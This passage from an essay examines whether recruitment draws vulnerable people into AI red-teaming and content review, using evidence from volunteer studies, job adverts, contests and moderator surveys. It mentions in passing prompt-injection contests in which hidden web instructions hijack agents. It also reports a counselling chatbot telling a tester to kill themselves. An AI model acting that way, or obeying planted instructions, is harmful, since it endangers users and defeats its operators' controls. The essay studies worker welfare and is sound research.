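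McGreal, who is openly critical of Zimbardo, replies that the last point proves very little. The experiment had 11 guards and 10 prisoners, and by his calculation a sample that small had less than a 9% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of personality. The claim that the participants were normal is also doubtful. Carnahan and McFarland calculated that the participants averaged about 4.6 on the original authoritarianism scale, compared with 3.8 among the people on whom it was developed. Haney and Zimbardo considered that gap too small to matter.

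Haney and Zimbardo's argument from random assignment is stronger. Chance decided who became a guard, so selection cannot explain why guards behaved so differently from prisoners. But random assignment within a group of volunteers does not show that people who ignored the advert would have behaved the same way.

In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) accept that situations are powerful and argue that part of their power lies in whom they attract. They also suggested that like-minded people may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse" (quoted in Jarrett, 2007, *Can good people really turn bad?*). If so, selection could matter even when each recruit is only slightly unusual. But they never put their applicants in a prison, so they could not test this. A simpler rival explanation is that the guards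 were coached to dehumanise the prisoners. Perry (2025), in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, reports that a book by the historian Thibault Le Texier documents this coaching.

The traits in this dispute mostly concern whether a person would endanger others, and they are of little use in predicting whether that person would be hurt. A trait that makes someone a worse guard might even make him a sturdier prisoner. Of the ten prisoners at Stanford, the five who broke down and left early had scored lower on authoritarianism than the five who stayed, though ten people are too few to establish anything.

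### Adverts that mention distress

No direct repeat of the prison advert experiment appears to have been published. The nearest later test, from Poland, measured something closer to vulnerability. Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Self-selection biases in psychological studies*, offered vouchers worth €35 to €50 for taking part in a study and varied what the advert said the study was about. They also approached 100 people who had never applied for a paid psychological study. Everyone answered 119 yes-or-no questions about symptoms of personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of thought and behaviour that cause distress or trouble with other people.

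| Subject of the advert | People | Average number of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| A recent crisis that led to low mood | 32 | 39.8 |
| A recent crisis, such as a bereavement | 45 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary life events | 50 | 26.5 |
| No advert (had never applied) | 100 | 20.3 |

The top row is unsurprising, because that advert asked for people in a low mood. Comparing the second and third rows is more useful, since neither advert mentioned mood. Kaźmierczak and colleagues report that the crisis advert drew people with more symptoms, but the gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. People who answered the crisis advert had also recently been through a crisis, which could itself have made them report more symptoms.

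Even the advert about ordinary life attracted people with more symptoms than those who had never applied. Kaźmierczak and colleagues suggest that some volunteers were looking for cheap psychological help. That motive would be stronger in people with greater need, as adverse selection requires. However, the researchers recruited the non-volunteers from their own local communities, and people may admit less to someone from their neighbourhood. The questionnaire also identified problems very widely. By its criteria, 40% of the non-volunteers had obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, although the researchers cite general-population rates of 4% to 15% for all personality disorders combined.

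The Polish study offers modest support for the idea that an advert's subject can attract troubled people. It did not test whether taking part harmed those people more than it harmed others, and talking to a psychologist about a bereavement might even have helped them.

### Volunteers at the World Trade Center

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, tens of thousands of people searched the ruins of the World Trade Center in New York or helped to clear them. Some were police officers or firefighters, while others turned up on their own. Emergency planners have mixed feelings about such volunteers. In *Strategies for Managing Volunteers during Incident Response*, Fernandez, Barbera and Van Dorp describe them as a significant resource but warn that they can create health and safety problems.

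*Differences in PTSD Prevalence and Associated Risk Factors Among World Trade Center Disaster Rescue and Recovery Workers* (Perrin, DiGrande and colleagues, 2007) analysed interviews with 28,962 of the workers, conducted two to three years after the disaster. A symptom checklist identified probable post-traumatic stress disorder in 12.4% of them. The rate was lowest among police, at 6.2%, and highest among volunteers who belonged to no organisation, at 21.2%.

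Adverse selection would produce this pattern. Nobody had assessed the unaffiliated volunteers before they arrived, and some may have come because they had lost a friend or could not bear to stay at home. Police officers had passed their force's selection process, and those who coped badly with violent scenes may have left the job years earlier.

But selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose that a history of trauma doubles a worker's risk. Even if every unaffiliated volunteer had such a history and no police officer did, the volunteers' rate would be only twice that of the police, but it was 3.4 times as high. Either several such differences combined to raise the volunteers' rate, or some part of their experience at the site was worse.

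The other results suggest that training and unfamiliar tasks mattered. After Perrin and colleagues adjusted for differences in background and exposure, construction and sanitation workers also had some of the highest risks. Employers had sent many of them, so eagerness to volunteer is a poor explanation for their symptoms. Their usual work, like that of the unaffiliated volunteers, had not prepared them for human remains. Long periods at the site were also more strongly associated with the disorder among people doing tasks that were unusual for their occupation, such as a builder fighting fires.

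These findings make it likely that preparation mattered, but they do not rule out selection. Workers were not randomly assigned to unfamiliar tasks, and those who took them on may have been the ones who found it hardest to refuse. Police officers may also have under-reported their symptoms because they feared losing their jobs. The interviews could not distinguish between these explanations because nobody had measured these workers' mental health before the attacks.

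### Who went to Mississippi?

The best comparison for political danger is Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that brought mostly white students from northern universities to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The risk was obvious, since in June, while some volunteers were still in training, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers, one of whom had just arrived as a summer volunteer.

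The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew before the summer began. Both groups had volunteered and written down their reasons before anyone knew who would drop out, so the people who withdrew are a much better comparison group than the public, who differ from activists in many ways.

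The reasons people had given for volunteering did not distinguish those who went from those who stayed at home, who had seemed just as committed to the cause. People were more likely to go if they belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, or had more and closer ties to others who were going.

In the participation model, a friend on the same bus raises the benefit by making the role more attractive. She might also reduce the harm by offering support, in which case the people with the strongest ties would be less vulnerable than the rest. But backing out in front of friends is embarrassing, and someone who goes to avoid that embarrassment may find it just as hard to leave later. McAdam could not distinguish these possibilities from his data, and the forms did not measure how well an applicant would cope with violence.

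Earlier activism is easier to interpret. Someone who had already joined a sit-in or been to jail knew more about what a hostile crowd or a cell was like and had chosen to continue. This favours people who can tolerate the danger, but also those who have been lucky so far. The organisers also filtered volunteers by asking them to cover their living costs and bring $500 for bail. This kept out people without money, who would have been the worst placed to deal with an arrest, but it did not test courage or resilience.

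AI safety organisations could repeat McAdam's comparison with little effort. A red team could record the experience, contacts and stated motives of everyone it accepted, then compare those who started with those who pulled out. If it also measured vulnerability at the application stage, it would learn whether the most vulnerable people were the ones who withdrew.

### Motive, knowledge and screening

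The groups differed in why they came, what they knew and who had checked them beforehand.

| Group | Main motive | Knowledge of the risk | Screening before the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be COVID-19 volunteers | Helping others | Poor, because the disease was new | None |
| Paid drug-trial volunteers | Pay | Consent forms and, for most, earlier trials | Medical checks |
| Applicants to the prison study | Probably pay and interest in the subject | A one-line advert | Questions about mental health and past offences |
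| Unaffiliated World Trade Center volunteers | Not measured | Little time to find out | None |
| Freedom Summer volunteers | Civil rights | Training and often earlier activism | Application forms and some interviews |

Volunteers' motives are a poor guide to their vulnerability. The people who offered to catch COVID-19 for the good of others had more money than average, while many of those who joined trials for pay had little. This suggests that appealing to the mission would attract people who are freer to leave. But neither group's motives show how its members would have coped with weeks of isolation. In the prison experiment, both adverts offered the same pay, so the difference between the applicants must have come from the description of the work or from chance.

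Knowledge of the risk affected who took part in Mississippi more than it could have in New York, because experienced activists had already tested their reactions on a smaller scale. People who had never handled human remains had no way to do that before they arrived in New York. Red-teamers resemble the Mississippi volunteers only if they can try the work briefly and then decline without embarrassment.

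Differences in screening are the biggest obstacle to comparing these groups. Trial clinics turn away people who are ill, and police forces reject some applicants and lose others over time. The people who remain may look resilient because volunteering attracts resilient people or because screening removed the rest. How well recruiters can screen depends on how accurate their tests are. Carnahan and McFarland's applicants still differed after the researchers had excluded 48 people, so a basic background check does not remove every difference an advert creates. The unaffiliated volunteers at the World Trade Center had neither screening nor training, and an AI company would be recruiting in much the same way if it took anyone willing to read violent text and started them the same day.

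## How are red-teamers and other safety workers recruited?

Few AI companies recruit testers as loosely as the World Trade Center site accepted volunteers, but most of the screening they describe publicly is for skill. They and their government partners find testers in five main ways: assigning their own employees, inviting outside experts, hiring contractors, offering prizes and holding public events. Nobody appears to have published how many people are recruited in each way.

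### Employees

Large AI companies have dedicated red teams, but Gillespie and colleagues note that staff in other departments, such as legal compliance, also attack products as part of their ordinary work. Although these employees chose to work for the company, they may never have chosen red-teaming and may be unable to refuse it.

Advantageous selection depends on people being free to refuse, and assignment by a manager removes that freedom. In the participation model, people who freely chose to take part at a benefit of 8 suffered an average harm of 6.6. If a manager picks testers at random from the same population, their average harm is 10, about 50% higher. This is not adverse selection, because the testers are on average only as vulnerable as their colleagues.

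Managers may also choose red-teamers in ways that are worse than random. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will rely on their minority employees to make up for a lack of diversity on the red team. If a manager asks an employee to draw out racist abuse from a model because she belongs to the group it targets, that membership may make her both a better tester and more easily hurt. The manager has then selected for vulnerability, even without appealing to career or mission.

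Employees have steady pay, and some companies offer them counselling. But they may not use it because they fear for their jobs or have demanding performance targets to meet.

### Outside experts

When OpenAI (2023) invited outsiders to join a standing Red Teaming Network, it listed more than twenty fields of interest, from chemistry to child safety. It paid members for each project, required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, and told applicants that as little as five hours a year would be useful. Among other criteria, it looked for people who had expertise, had no conflicts of interest and were "Passionate about improving AI safety". The call did not mention distressing content.

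Choosing people for their passion could strengthen a selection effect, because applicants who underestimate the harm will probably seem keener than those who have thought hard about it. Working only five hours a year would limit the damage, though.

A year later, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, and that this is especially concerning for members of marginalised groups. They called mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent crucial, but they covered these measures in one sentence and did not explain what testers consent to or who provides the mental health support.

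Ahmad and colleagues also recommend varying a red team's members by gender, age, education, language and location, because different models need different testers. The 2023 call had asked for applicants' "lived experiences" and favoured underrepresented groups, so OpenAI was seeking out some of the people it considered most at risk. They may notice failures that others miss, which is a good reason to recruit them, but recruiting them makes informed consent more important. Testers would have to consent to the particular material they are going to see, not just to "red-teaming" in general.

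Some outside experts get prestige or free use of a model instead of money. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers also see a model before their competitors do, which may give them a head start in research or business. They treat this early access as a fairness problem. It also appeals to ambitious researchers, and there is no obvious reason it would attract vulnerable people more than others.

Companies also recruit through universities. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes its External Red Team Alliance, which has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a separate network of specialists to test models directly. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research, with no restrictions on its use, according to Pistorius (2026). The professor who accepts such a gift may not be the person who reads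 the output. If she passes distressing work to her doctoral students, they are in much the same position as employees, because they need her goodwill and her references.

### From DEF CON to prize contests

Public events reach people whom companies would probably not have hired. The best known is the 2023 event at DEF CON, where the volunteers, who numbered at least 2,000, included novices, doctoral students, security consultants and some professional red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues credit the event with showing that organisers could bring together a wider range of perspectives than most companies have on their red teams.

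The DEF CON organisers had therapists on call in case some output upset participants. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help without asking for it. A volunteer might be embarrassed to leave a room full of hackers to see a therapist, or might feel fine until the following week. It is also quite possible that hardly anyone was harmed, since a short visit to a conference exposes people to much less of this material than a month-long contract does.

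Since then, the largest public exercises have been online contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In March and April 2025, its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 to people who could make AI agents break their rules. Agents are AI systems that can take actions, such as making a payment. The UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provided the money. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, according to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*.

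A later, smaller contest drew 464 people, who made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, Gray Swan reported in March 2026. The American standards agency NIST noted that at least one attack had succeeded against every model. In October 2026 the company launched a competition with $300,000 in prizes, its largest yet according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Contestants try to hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in web pages or forum posts that it will read.

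Most contestants earn little. An equal split of the 2025 contest's prizes would have given each participant about $86 for roughly 900 attempts. Gray Swan instead ranked participants by how many of their attacks succeeded, and paid nobody until they had earned at least $100. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute. The 2026 contest platform offers training certificates and a chance to join the company's paid testing projects.

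A contest is a long audition for people who want a career in red-teaming. It selects for skill and for willingness to keep attacking a model for hours. Some people can do that because the material does not bother them, while others find it hard to stop even when it does. A leaderboard does not show which contestants belong to which group.

The 2025 contest page had no content warning and mentioned no support. This matters less than it would in a contest about abuse, because most of the tasks involved leaking confidential data or triggering forbidden transactions. Anyone could register. Gray Swan vets entrants to its private contests, where AI companies sometimes supply models without their usual safeguards, and requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Vetting therefore increases with the danger a tester could pose to others, which may be unrelated to how easily the tester would be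 hurt.

Gray Swan may find it harder to be selective in future. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. The platform's community has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if the company had not worked to keep members interested.

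### What the adverts offer

Contractors do much of the work with the most disturbing text. Some are recruited through outsourcing firms, often overseas, and others through crowdwork. For a 2022 study, Anthropic asked several hundred crowdworkers to make a chatbot misbehave. Companies also advertise directly for more experienced people. In *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026), Cohere seeks part-time contractors in Canada and the United States to write adversarial prompts and rate the results. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI laboratories, has posted a listing titled *AI Safety Red Teamer*.

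The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, runs an opportunities board. One listing, *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety*, offers creative writers and technologists a four-to-six-week contract to test a leading laboratory's model. The contract would pay between $1,200 and $12,000 in total, depending on the hours and the rate.

The table compares these adverts with the 2025 contest and Microsoft's programme.

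| Source | Main appeal | Pay | Warning about content | Support named | Screening named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, June 2026 | Mission, through a lasting effect on the technology | US$40 or C$45 an hour | Sexual, violent and psychologically disturbing material | None | Experience, writing test, video call |
| Mercor, undated | Mission, plus work with leading researchers | $70–84 an hour | "Sensitive domains", but no mention of distress | None | Degree, five years' experience |
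| *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety*, undated | Mission and career | $30–50 an hour | None | None | US citizenship |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Prizes, job interviews and helping to secure AI | Share of $171,800 | None | None | None |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | Independent safety research | Unrestricted gifts to laboratories | None | None | Microsoft chose the laboratories |

These are only a few examples, and the effective altruism listing is an AI-generated summary of an advert that may have included more. Employers may also tell applicants later about hazards and support.

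Most of these recruiters combine appeals that economists have tried to separate. The board labels the red-teaming contract as a route to "direct high impact", a way to build career capital (skills and connections that help in later jobs), and a way for people to test whether they suit the career. *AI Red Teamer*, a listing for the company Trajectory Labs, carries the same three labels. If recruits to such roles turned out to be unusually vulnerable, nobody could tell from the adverts which appeal had attracted them. The board's readers have probably already thought about AI risk, so a mission appeal there may change little about who applies.

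Cohere is the most candid about the hazard. It describes the material four times and asks for "emotional resilience", but the hiring steps it lists test writing and judgment. Applicants therefore largely vouch for their own resilience, and those who need the work have good reason to do so. Later steps might reveal more, and a clear warning may deter some people who would be harmed.

Cohere also pays a hazard supplement, which makes up US$10 of the hourly rate in the US and C$15 in Canada. A US contractor who works the minimum 16 hours a week earns $160 a week in hazard pay, which might cover one private therapy session. Contractors get no health benefits, so they would have to arrange the therapy themselves. Everyone in the same country receives the same supplement, so it cannot by itself make selection adverse, but it does bring in some people who would otherwise have protected themselves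 by declining.

Mercor's terms vary more between adverts. Mercor's *AI Red Team* (2025) offered novices $54 to $111 an hour, with a higher top rate than the advert for people with five years' experience, and promised "wellness support". In the Cologne gambling experiment, higher payments drew in more of the people who found learning difficult. Generous offers to novices may have a similar effect, because novices are likely to find it hardest to investigate what the work is like.

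In its advert *AI Red-Teamer*, Mercor makes the more sensitive projects optional. This is a valuable protection because an employee may not be free to refuse such work. But in another advert, Mercor bases pay partly on how sensitive the material is. If both terms apply to the same project and the worst material pays most, contractors who need money will find that material harder to refuse. Mercor also pays up to $340 for referring a successful candidate, so applicants may first hear about the job from a friend who will be paid if they take it.

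### Curiosity and fun

Many of the first people to attack chatbots did not answer an advert. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included a senior research scientist and someone who kept the inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun, and one said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" They mostly worked in their own time.

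Many were also worried about what the technology might do, and some of them wanted to show that AI companies had less control over their models than they believed. Others had career reasons. One admitted, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Several enjoyed the attention, including one who posted a rap song in the style of Chaucer that reached about 100,000 people.

Fun could be a safer motive than career or mission. A person who enjoys attacking a chatbot probably finds the results less upsetting than most people would. Selection would then be advantageous, because the most vulnerable people would benefit least from the work. However, these red-teamers often enjoyed the trick rather than the content. For example, they got models to recommend cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead, which is closer to a joke than to a month of role-playing an abuser. They could also stop whenever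 they liked, although one described sinking into "a sort of a trance state" and getting trapped for an hour or two.

Testing chatbots alone also has risks. One of the 28 participants tested a counselling chatbot by describing some ordinary personal problems, and it replied that the participant should probably kill themselves. The participant described the exchange calmly, but someone in a worse state could have typed the same thing, with no recruiter to screen them and no colleague nearby.

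The interviews give an incomplete picture of who does this work. Inie and colleagues approached the people who were most active in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, which would miss anyone who had tried the work, hated it and stopped. Nearly all the participants were men. The researchers suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology, but they also approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

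Interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) with people who study red-teaming found more professional motives. Some had seen users get around a chatbot's safeguards and wanted to understand how. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, or were responding to influences within their organisations. The change may reflect whom the researchers asked. But if red-teaming has become more of a job and less of a game, fewer recruits will have already learned in their spare time whether they can tolerate it.

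### Who can afford the legal risk?

Contestants, employees and invited experts have permission to attack the models they test, within the rules they have accepted. A person who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative usually lacks that permission, so the company can close her account, and in some cases she could face a lawsuit or prosecution.

American law only partly protects red-teamers. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. This should help someone who shows that a chatbot can be tricked into revealing private data, but perhaps not someone who shows that a chatbot encourages self-harm, which may not count as a security flaw. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who research bias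 and similar faults in AI from the rules on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

Britain's 1990 Computer Misuse Act included no public-interest defence for unauthorised testing. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers. Such a promise would remove much of the risk, but only at the companies that made it.

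Legal risk affects who volunteers because it falls more heavily on freelancers than on employees. If a test carries a 2% chance of a dispute that would cost $60,000, the expected cost is $1,200 to a freelancer and close to nothing to an employee whose company pays the lawyers. Suppose two freelancers each value the test at $1,000. The one who knows the odds declines, while the one who thinks they are 1% expects to lose only $600 and goes ahead. Among equally motivated freelancers, those who understand the law will tend to stay away. Those who remain may include very dedicated people, people with little to lose, and people who do not know what they are risking.

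American federal law offers only a narrow defence for tests that might produce child sexual abuse material. It protects a person charged with possessing fewer than three such images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, so it could cover an accident but is unlikely to cover a systematic test.

Lawmakers who want to permit this testing have to decide whom to trust. A safe harbor for anyone acting in good faith, like the one OpenAI has asked American states to enact, could protect independent testers. But it might also attract people who want the images and would claim to be testers if caught, and the police would have to work out who was telling the truth. The British government's 2025 proposal would instead authorise particular organisations in advance, such as AI developers and child-protection charities. This would make it harder for an impostor to claim protection,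 but independent testers would first have to join an approved organisation, which would decide how carefully to check whether they could cope with the work.

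## Is the harm among these workers caused by the work or by who takes it?

Researchers have found plenty of distress among people who test AI systems or review disturbing content. But almost all of them studied people who were already doing the work, so it is hard to tell how much of the distress comes from the work and how much from who takes it.

### Red-teamers, moderators and labellers

Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who handled harmful content for a living and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, then held workshops with 14. The participants moderated online content, labelled data for AI systems or red-teamed AI systems, and many did more than one of these jobs. The researchers recruited them through technology companies, contractors and referrals.

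Some workers described effects that continued after work, including poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt. One could no longer watch television shows involving crimes against children or severe violence. Another, whose job included generating harmful content, had studied white supremacist blogs to learn how people talked there. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. If that is common, a recruiter who picks the most skilled testers may also pick those who will feel most guilty.

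The survey ratings suggested milder harm than the interviews did. Participants rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between fair and good, and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who spent more hours a day with the material without a break tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of 0.43. Exposure could explain this, but the hours were not assigned at random, and people who cannot refuse long shifts may also have money worries that keep them awake.

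Only nine of the 67 workers in the sample had done any red-teaming, and five of those also moderated or labelled content. The nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with the material, while most of the sample spent 30 to 40. The averages for sleep and nightmares therefore mainly describe moderators. The workshops included only one person who identified as an AI tester. Of eleven problems, moral injury was among the three that participants were least inclined to recognise.

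### Does playing the aggressor do more harm than reading?

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming has its own danger because testers help create the harmful content. They call this work "interactional labor". They base their argument on jobs in which people take part in violence, citing the veterans who had killed in war and also slaughterhouse workers, who have higher rates of depression and anxiety than other people and show symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

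They then explain why taking part might do lasting damage. One explanation is moral injury. Another is the psychologist Higgins's theory that people become distressed when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be. A tester who is good at persuading a model to plan a kidnapping may start to wonder why she is good at it. Finally, they cite the virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, in which participants reacted physically to hurting someone they knew was not real.

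The analogy with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers is weak in two ways. Those workers kill living beings, so their guilt is about something that happened, whereas a red-teamer's victim is imaginary. Selection could also explain part of the difference between people who kill for work and people who don't, because nobody is assigned to kill at random, and those who take slaughterhouse jobs may have had few other choices.

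Actors are a closer match because they play villains without hurting anyone. But Pendse and colleagues turn to actors mainly for ways of coping with such roles, which doesn't show that the roles make people ill. Actors also speak lines that someone else wrote. This difference may matter, because one person Zhang and colleagues interviewed liked using a prepared list of prompts for the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this". Playing the aggressor therefore plausibly carries a special danger, but the direct evidence consists of a few interviews and personal accounts.

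### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

An early Anthropic study seems to point the other way. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say harmful things. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and the Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. The researchers reported that the workers enjoyed the task and felt motivated by the goal of making AI less harmful.

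After interviewing people who managed similar risks at technology companies, the researchers warned workers what they might see, let them choose their own topics and encouraged them to take breaks. In a second task, Upwork workers read and rated other people's attacks. The researchers thought this task could be riskier, so they let these reviewers preview and skip any conversation, and kept in daily contact with them in a shared chat channel.

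They gave their well-being survey only to these reviewers. Fifteen people sent in 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"):

| Feeling | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |

The reviewers were clearly not upset, though they were not very inspired either. But the survey did not include the people who wrote the attacks, so it is weak evidence against Pendse and colleagues, although they describe it as a survey of red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to test whether playing the aggressor does more harm than reading, because some people had written the conversations that others read, but they would have needed to survey both groups.

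Selection could also have produced the positive answers. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, over 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. At ten conversations an hour, most workers spent no more than a few hours on the task. Anyone who hated it could stop after the first five conversations, so those who continued for 60 hours presumably did not mind it. The people running the survey were also paying the reviewers, one of whom added "Happy to do more of these", so the reviewers may have had a reason to answer positively.

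The study is now mainly of historical interest. The chatbots could only write text, and most conversations lasted four turns or fewer. Some workers reused a template to request insults beginning with a particular letter. The study shows that light, optional work with good safeguards need not upset people, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a month of abusive role-play.

### Content moderators

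Researchers have studied content moderators far more than red-teamers. For *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) had 188 moderators, recruited through social media and professional contacts, complete a ten-question scale of psychological distress. They found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of the moderators. Pendse and colleagues give this figure as 93.1%, but that is the share who scored outside the healthy range, including people with only mild symptoms. Since 53% scored above the threshold that separates clinical from non-clinical groups, about 40% were outside the healthy range but below that threshold.

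Even the correct figures are high. Spence and colleagues note that in another study, only a quarter of police officers who deal with child abuse material scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. They suggest that moderators may see more distressing material than the police. But police forces also select and train their officers, so the difference could come from exposure, training or selection.

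Moderators who saw distressing content every day were significantly more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference was no longer significant after Spence and colleagues controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and whether people felt bad about taking breaks. They concluded that good working conditions protect moderators. That may be true, but the distress may also have come first, since someone who is depressed may withdraw from her colleagues and feel guilty about resting.

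For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco repeated the research at a single international company. Of the 160 moderators they surveyed, just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress and a third had low well-being, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*. The rate of distress was lower than in the earlier survey, which may be because this company treated its staff better than most. Distressed moderators may also be more likely to answer a public appeal on social media, which would have raised the rate in the earlier survey.

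*I've Seen Enough*, by Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), is the most useful recent study for the causal question. They surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, and separately assessed 45 people in the United States. Some of the 45 were moderators, and the others labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see much graphic material. In both samples, about 26% of moderators had probable PTSD and 42% to 49% had probable depression. Since 2013, the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use has included repeatedly viewing details of traumatic events at work among the possible causes of PTSD.

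Trained interviewers diagnosed the American participants. Compared with the other workers, moderators were 8.2 times as likely to have a current mood disorder and 2.15 times as likely to have ever had major depression. The lifetime figure could reflect selection, because some moderators may have first become depressed before they took the job.

Comparing the two ratios gives a rough test of whether the work contributed to the moderators' depression. Suppose the work had no effect and moderators simply had more depression in their past. Anyone who is depressed now has, by definition, a history of depression. If people with that history were equally likely to be depressed now in both groups, moderators would be about 2.15 times as likely to be depressed now. The actual ratio was almost four times as large. Either the work brought on or prolonged some of the depression, or the moderators' earlier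 depressions had been worse.

This test treats every current mood disorder as depression, and the sample is very small. If moderators were 8.2 times as likely to be ill, at most 12% of the comparison group, or five people, can have been ill. One or two more cases in that group would have made the ratio much smaller. The result is some evidence of an exposure effect, but it should not carry much weight until someone repeats the test with more people.

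Gauthier and colleagues also found that moderators with more negative thoughts about themselves, more stress in their lives and more avoidant ways of coping had worse symptoms, both when they first answered and three months later. Because they were already working as moderators when they first answered, a tendency to negative thinking could be a vulnerability they brought to the job or equally an effect of it.

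Poor measurement adds to the uncertainty. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, reviewed 143 papers that validated psychological measures in related occupations. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt to content reviewing, but serious gaps in validation for the regions where the work is common. Gauthier and colleagues recruited their larger sample from India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. If people there describe low mood differently, a standard cut-off could count too many or too few of them as depressed. This would matter less if researchers gave each person the same questionnaire before and after starting the job, because much of the error would cancel out.

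### Reading real people's conversations

People who read users' conversations with chatbots face a different problem from red-teamers, because the users are real people. One such reader, a woman the Pulitzer Center calls Sarah, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. According to the same report, an OpenAI team cannot keep up with disturbing messages and reads the darkest of them too late to help.

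Reading such messages too late could cause moral injury even without role-play, since the term also covers failing to prevent harm. A reviewer who finds a week-old message about suicide cannot reassure herself, as a red-teamer can, that nobody was hurt. The people who most want to protect users may feel this most strongly, which would make appealing to the mission riskier when recruiting reviewers than when recruiting testers. This is only a hypothesis. Cox reported that hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT conversations, which would be a large enough group to study, but no published research appears to have measured their mental health.

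### Why surveys of current workers mislead

None of these studies measured people before they started the work. Researchers can ask workers to recall how they felt beforehand, but depressed workers may remember earlier years as worse than they were, and those who blame the job may remember them as better. Medical records would be more reliable, though they leave out everyone who never saw a doctor.

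Surveys of current workers also leave out those who have left. The moderators Spence and colleagues surveyed had been in the job for more than four years on average, and their distress did not vary with length of service. Perhaps people get used to the material, or perhaps those who could not had already left.

When workers quit early, a survey of those who remain can understate or overstate the harm, depending on who left. Suppose the work makes 20 of 100 new moderators distressed. If half of the distressed workers quit, along with a tenth of the others, the survey will find distress in 12% of those who remain. But the distressed workers might be the ones who have trouble finding other jobs. If only a tenth of them quit, and half of the others move on to better jobs, the survey will find distress in 31%, even though the work harmed the same number of people.

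Non-disclosure agreements affect which workers researchers hear from. Testers under the strictest contracts are probably the least likely to talk, and they may see the worst material. Gillespie and colleagues point out that outsiders have few chances to study commercial red teams and that companies have little incentive to disclose what happens in them. To reassure participants, Spence and colleagues did not ask who employed them, and neither did Zhang and colleagues, so neither team could check whether the distress was concentrated at a few badly run companies.

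Secrecy could also contribute to the harm if it stops workers from talking to their friends about a bad day. Companies may have legal reasons not to investigate the harm too closely. Gonzalez and Matias note that companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators diagnosed with PTSD. Assessing workers' mental health at the start could help a company show that an illness came before the job, but assessing it again later could help a worker show that it did not.

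Finally, it is hard to infer anything from how many people use counselling. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support, but only 72% used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One red-teamer did not feel affected enough to go. Another interviewee said the sessions were "not for vendors" (outside contractors). A third found them a waste of time because the rules did not allow participants to discuss problems from outside work. A company that counted only visits would treat all three as healthy. It could also overestimate the harm if a good counsellor attracted many people who were only mildly troubled.

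### A study that would separate the two effects

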